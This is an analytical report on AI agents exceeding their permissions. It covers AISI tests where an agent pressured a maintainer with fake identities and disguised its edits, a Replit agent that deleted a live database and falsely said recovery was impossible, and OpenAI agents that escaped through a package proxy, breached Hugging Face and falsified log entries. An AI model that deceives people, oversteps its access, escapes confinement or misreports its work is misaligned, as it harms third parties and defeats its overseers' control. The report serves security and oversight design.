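The percentages are imprecise because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's true rate under these conditions is about 11% to 35%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol's it is under 1% to about 15%. The other five models never exceeded their permissions, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, so this is weak evidence that they are safer.

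The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions.

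The maintainer refused approval, which was a chokepoint in this project because the agent could not add its code without it or grant it to itself. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

This was not privilege escalation in the usual sense, because the agents had permission to use the internet and none tried to break out of its sandbox, unlike those in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. AISI wanted the agents to download tools, not deceive strangers, but the same network access allowed both. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

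Some of the instructions also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without breaking the rules. A near-impossible task probably encourages rule-breaking, so the 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 breaks the rules on ordinary work. But the agent also broke them in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### The belief that the targets were not real

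At first, AISI could not tell whether the agent thought it was attacking a simulation or knew it was attacking a stranger, which would be a different mistake. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation and asked the model directly about the limits of its task.

Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

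The same problem could arise in the shop without deception. If the repair agent wrongly concludes that the live order database is a test copy, it may delete the database to get a clean start. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would find an innocent explanation, but a gate can check which database the command would affect without relying on that reasoning.

Anthropic has reported four other cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems, all during hacking tests from one outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports some of the outcomes: Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, an internal research model attacked other organizations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked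 a real company's website in four runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames two faults in the models: recklessness in pursuing a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away signs of a real connection so they could keep believing they were in a simulation. It also blames the test's design, and now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has misconfigured the network, the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies.

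The rate of these incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

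The shop needs to know how often agents exceed their permissions when they do ordinary jobs and sometimes get the chance. Neither count measures this. The four incidents in 481 million transcripts come from a set that includes a vast number of transcripts in which the model had no way to reach the outside world. The nine bad runs in 43 come from a test that combined a hard task, an open network and missing safeguards.

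### Forms, paywalls and a health portal

Evidence from less extreme settings consists mostly of individual cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several ways Claude overstepped on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, evaded limits on its web-fetching tool, and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behavior much less severe than the four hacking-test incidents.

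Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip through a police website form for unsolved murders. The model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

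Whoever wrote those instructions had tried to list the dangerous actions, as the first premise requires the shop to do, but the list was incomplete. A rule that allowed only submissions on an approved list would have stopped the tip even though nobody had imagined it. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

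In another case, the people affected took even longer to find out. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Delays of two or three months matter to the proposal because operations stay low-stakes only if someone notices mistakes quickly. An agent that makes 250 decisions a day can repeat a mistake more than 20,000 times in three months.

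### Credentials within reach

Anthropic has also measured how often its models use access they happen to find. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported results from a deliberately weakened sandbox in which a model could reach credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the re-created AISI test but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed the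 test. Improvement from training should carry over to the shop, but models that behaved well because they suspected a test may behave worse in the shop, where nothing looks like one.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise the measured rate. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often treated real people as simulated and attacked them. A model might therefore exceed its permissions more often when it believes the situation is simulated, and less often when it believes someone is grading its conduct. Unless testers know which belief the model held, they cannot tell whether their figure is too high or too low.

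Whatever the true rates are, the shop can change how often its agents have the opportunity to exceed their permissions. Suppose the repair agent does 40 jobs a day and finds a password it was not supposed to have in one of every 50 jobs.

| Model's rate of misuse | Password within reach in 1 job in 50 | Password within reach in 1 job in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (Mythos 5) | One misuse every 3 days | One every 320 days |
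| 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) | One misuse every 40 days | One every 11 years |

Changing the model makes misuse about 13 times rarer, and removing most of the stray passwords makes it 100 times rarer. The shop can check the removal by searching for passwords, and it will keep the benefit when it changes models again.

In July 2025, during ordinary use, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted an application's live database after its user had told it to make no changes without permission. The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, who was building the application with the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that restoring the data was impossible, but Lemkin got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep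 development databases separate from live ones.

Unlike AISI's agents, this one broke a clear prohibition. Telling agents what not to do is still worthwhile, since it removes one reason for overstepping and takes almost no effort. But Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to read, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database until Replit removed that access in response.

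People learn about cases like this only when someone notices the damage and reports it publicly. Nobody knows how many similar jobs went well or how many failures companies fixed without telling anyone, so these cases show that the harm can happen, but not how often.

### When the agent is its own attacker

Replit's agent had already provided a counterexample to SEAgent's assumption when Ji and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, and the AISI tests added more serious ones. The researchers stated the assumption openly and used it to limit the problem they studied, but their definition of privilege escalation is not limited in this way.

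How much this weakens a defense like SEAgent depends on the rules it enforces. Suppose the shop's refund agent may not send money after reading a stranger's message unless Maria approves. If the agent has read only the shop's own records and decides by itself to clear a backlog by refunding every open order, that rule doesn't apply. A rule that no agent may delete the live database would apply whatever the agent's reason. SEAgent's policies can include both kinds of rule, but its perfect score came from tests that included an attacker, so the score is weak evidence of how many unprompted actions the same policies would catch.

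CaMeL has a similar gap because it assumes the model writing the plan is trying to do what the user asked. If that model adds an unnecessary and harmful step, the data involved may all carry trusted labels.

The tendency to overstep can come from training, which the shop cannot inspect. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulated tests afterward, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other organizations' systems and try repeatedly to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment shows that two models with similar abilities can differ greatly in how readily they overstep. It does not show how often such attempts would work against real defenses, because another model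 simulated the results of every action.

Each time the shop replaces the model behind its repair agent, it therefore no longer knows how often the agent will exceed its permissions. The old model's good record is a poor reason to give the new one the database password. AISI (2026) has rebuilt its testing environment since July and now holds that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

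## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident is the closest thing so far to a real test of the chokepoint proposal, because OpenAI had confined agents it did not trust and routed their network access through a single component. That component failed several times, and people still disagree about what the failures show.

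### How OpenAI meant to confine the agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact agents in other sandboxes. The agents needed packages, so OpenAI let them install these through a proxy. The proxy was OpenAI's own installation of Artifactory, a product from the software company JFrog that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said its only network access was package installation through the proxy.

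OpenAI had sensible reasons for this design. According to its technical report, the proxy reduced direct contact with the outside world and made package installation more reliable. Letting tens of thousands of sandboxes connect to public registries themselves would have been much harder to control and monitor. The shop's repair agent would need something similar, because it cannot repair code without the packages the code imports.

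But unlike the shop's payment gate, whose job is to refuse bad requests, Artifactory exists to fetch things for whoever asks, and it needs internet access to do so.

### From a note to an intrusion

The trouble began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training other models in the same environment. An agent needed a file that someone had left out of its task, so it left a note on the proxy to ask whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own.

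| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message on the proxy |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the proxy |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator-level control of the proxy |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues |
| July 4–7 | Heavy use by agents knocks the proxy offline; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its evaluations |
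| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They also copied four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of running their first command, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

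OpenAI was slow to realize that its own agents were responsible. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool's sensors.

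OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behavior: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

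The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, so they relied heavily on AI to read them. The AI they used included an agent that had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators do not believe the agent deceived them but cannot rule it out. OpenAI could also redact their report, and their scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

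### The premises that failed

The first premise is that the defender, here OpenAI, can list its high-stakes operations. OpenAI used the proxy as a convenient way to install packages, but it also gave agents skilled at hacking a route to the public internet. The proxy would have failed the payment-card industry's test, which is based on what an attacker with administrator control of a component could do. The message board was another gap in the list. One note asking for a missing file is harmless, but tens of thousands of messages let the agents combine their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

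The second premise, that every path passes a check, failed because OpenAI blocked the agents' own internet access but not the proxy's. When the proxy used its own connection on the agents' behalf, it became a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. On July 9, one agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the proxy. In May, other agents had got out through a separate service that OpenAI provided for limited web browsing. OpenAI has found no evidence that this route contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion.

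The agents also held more authority than they needed, contrary to the third premise. Many sandboxes shared a proxy credential that let them write files as well as fetch packages. OpenAI removed this credential from new work on July 5 and 6, but the agents could still communicate. According to Wijk and colleagues, the second message board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because Artifactory isn't designed to prevent its users from communicating. Narrow permissions can therefore fail if the software behind them does more than its owner expects. Excessive authority also worsened the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The software developer Simon Willison's notes on an OpenAI talk mention service accounts with excessive permissions (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

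Under the fourth premise, the chokepoint has to withstand attack. Artifactory is a large, general-purpose product, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI's July repairs blocked the method the agents had used in June to become administrators, but by July 13 the agents had found another. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of an Artifactory vulnerability that, according to public reports, attackers were already exploiting.

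The fifth premise, that the check can recognize an improper request, failed first. The agents needed no flaw to set up the original message board, since they used a credential OpenAI had given them to write files they were allowed to write. The proxy treated a note to another agent like any other file. Hugging Face faced a similar problem when agents arrived with 14 working credentials they had found exposed on the internet.

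### The alerts that did not stop it

A team at OpenAI noticed parts of this in late May, when it saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

The June 27 alert was a better opportunity to intervene. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the proxy to pass messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

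Hugging Face's own monitoring also fell short. Its system connected the early signals but "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality", according to the company's timeline, quoted in *Deviant Machines* (2026).

 

In Christiano's terms, an alert keeps the stakes low only if someone acts on it in time.

### What held

Some barriers worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and that it had verified that its software supply chain was clean. Many developers build on what Hugging Face hosts, so a tampered model or package could have spread the harm widely. However, the company published the disclosure only three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still assessing the damage. OpenAI later reported that agents had copied private data into public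 datasets, so Hugging Face's finding is best read as covering the material that other people rely on.

Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal ran on its platform, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's platform and isolation were not breached (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is encouraging because the agents had full control inside the customer's sandbox. But they may have had little reason to break out, since the sandbox already gave them an internet connection.

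Narrow permissions helped in at least one case. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a Hugging Face server's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that server. When it tried to read secrets stored elsewhere in the system, Hugging Face's access controls blocked the attempt.

The reliability of the agents' activity records is less clear. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding that agents had falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These falsifications were small and obvious tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out better-hidden ones.

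### How unusual the conditions were

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the instructions it gives its products, or the second model that reviews risky actions. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board.

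Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, but they kept cheating because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A defender who had guarded only the answers would have misjudged the agents' goal.

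Training also made the problem worse. The main research model trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were still open, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. A gap in confinement can therefore cause problems even after it is fixed, if a model has learned to look for similar gaps.

The shop's agents would face few of these conditions at once, because they would have product safeguards and no instructions to hack anything. But the trouble at OpenAI began with an impossible job assigned by mistake, and the shop will sometimes make the same mistake, such as by asking an agent to fix a fault in code that is missing from its sandbox.

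### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's technical report concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the larger group of machines. It is also restricting outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations and preventing agents from changing their own network limits.

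Adding layers of defense does not ensure that they are independent. In the old design, the sandbox and the network controls were separate, but agents could get around both through the proxy. The agents also had access to credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which shows that an attack on one layer can threaten the layer meant to detect it. The new rules still allow high-risk agents to use a cached internet service for some work. Agents got out through a service of that kind in May, so this one needs as much scrutiny as the package proxy should have had.

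OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems, because a series of small changes can open an unintended security gap. Such repeated testing supports the second premise better than a single review does.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident. The new rule for responders may matter more. They are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was genuine, so this rule would have called for a pause if the system had rated it as severe.

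Better instructions could reduce the number of attempts. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product Codex could cut the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of the baseline. But the baseline was high. If the same reduction applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, up to 12 would remain. A smaller group would probably have achieved much less, but it took only one agent to start the main board and only one to find the exposed Hugging Face credentials.

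### Do chokepoints fail, or did OpenAI never build one?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle." Developers can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months they will have more capable agents, which will search for new holes if they have the same motives. Cotra wants developers to agree on standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat.

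The events of early July support this view. OpenAI repaired the proxy and restarted its evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8. This also weakens the argument in JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. Fast repairs are valuable, but the agents got past this one within a day.

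Security specialists have tended to blame the environment's design. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI had not built the environment to run hostile code. OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but gave them all access to one shared component with an internet connection. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape a classic containment failure and warns that blocking outbound internet access does not close every way out.

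An experiment supports part of this criticism. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-created the first stage of the incident, in which agents coordinated through a channel that nobody had assigned to them. The paper recommends building sandboxes without shared services, because a rule against using them failed. The experiment ran offline, so it could not reproduce the escape.

The second reading fits the evidence better. The proxy met none of the criteria for a reference monitor, because it did not check every access, could be tampered with and was too large to verify. When an agent attacked OpenAI's network controls directly on July 9, they blocked the connection, and the agent succeeded only by going around them. The incident did not test a small, verified gate like the ones in DARPA's helicopter. More capable attackers cannot invalidate a correct proof, but they may find cases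 where its assumptions fail.

This reply is open to the same objection as the one in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, that it could excuse any failure. In this case, though, the main weaknesses were visible beforehand. Without knowing about any undiscovered flaw, a reviewer could have asked who could write to the proxy, how many agents shared its credential and what the proxy could reach.

But OpenAI, which has far more security expertise than the shop, had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure. Although the incident is only weak evidence that a well-built chokepoint will fail, it is strong evidence that a capable organization can wrongly believe it has one.

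The shop can avoid this particular mistake by copying approved packages into the repair agent's sandbox before each job, so the agent needs no proxy. If the agent needs another package, it has to stop and ask, and the repair takes longer. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident began.
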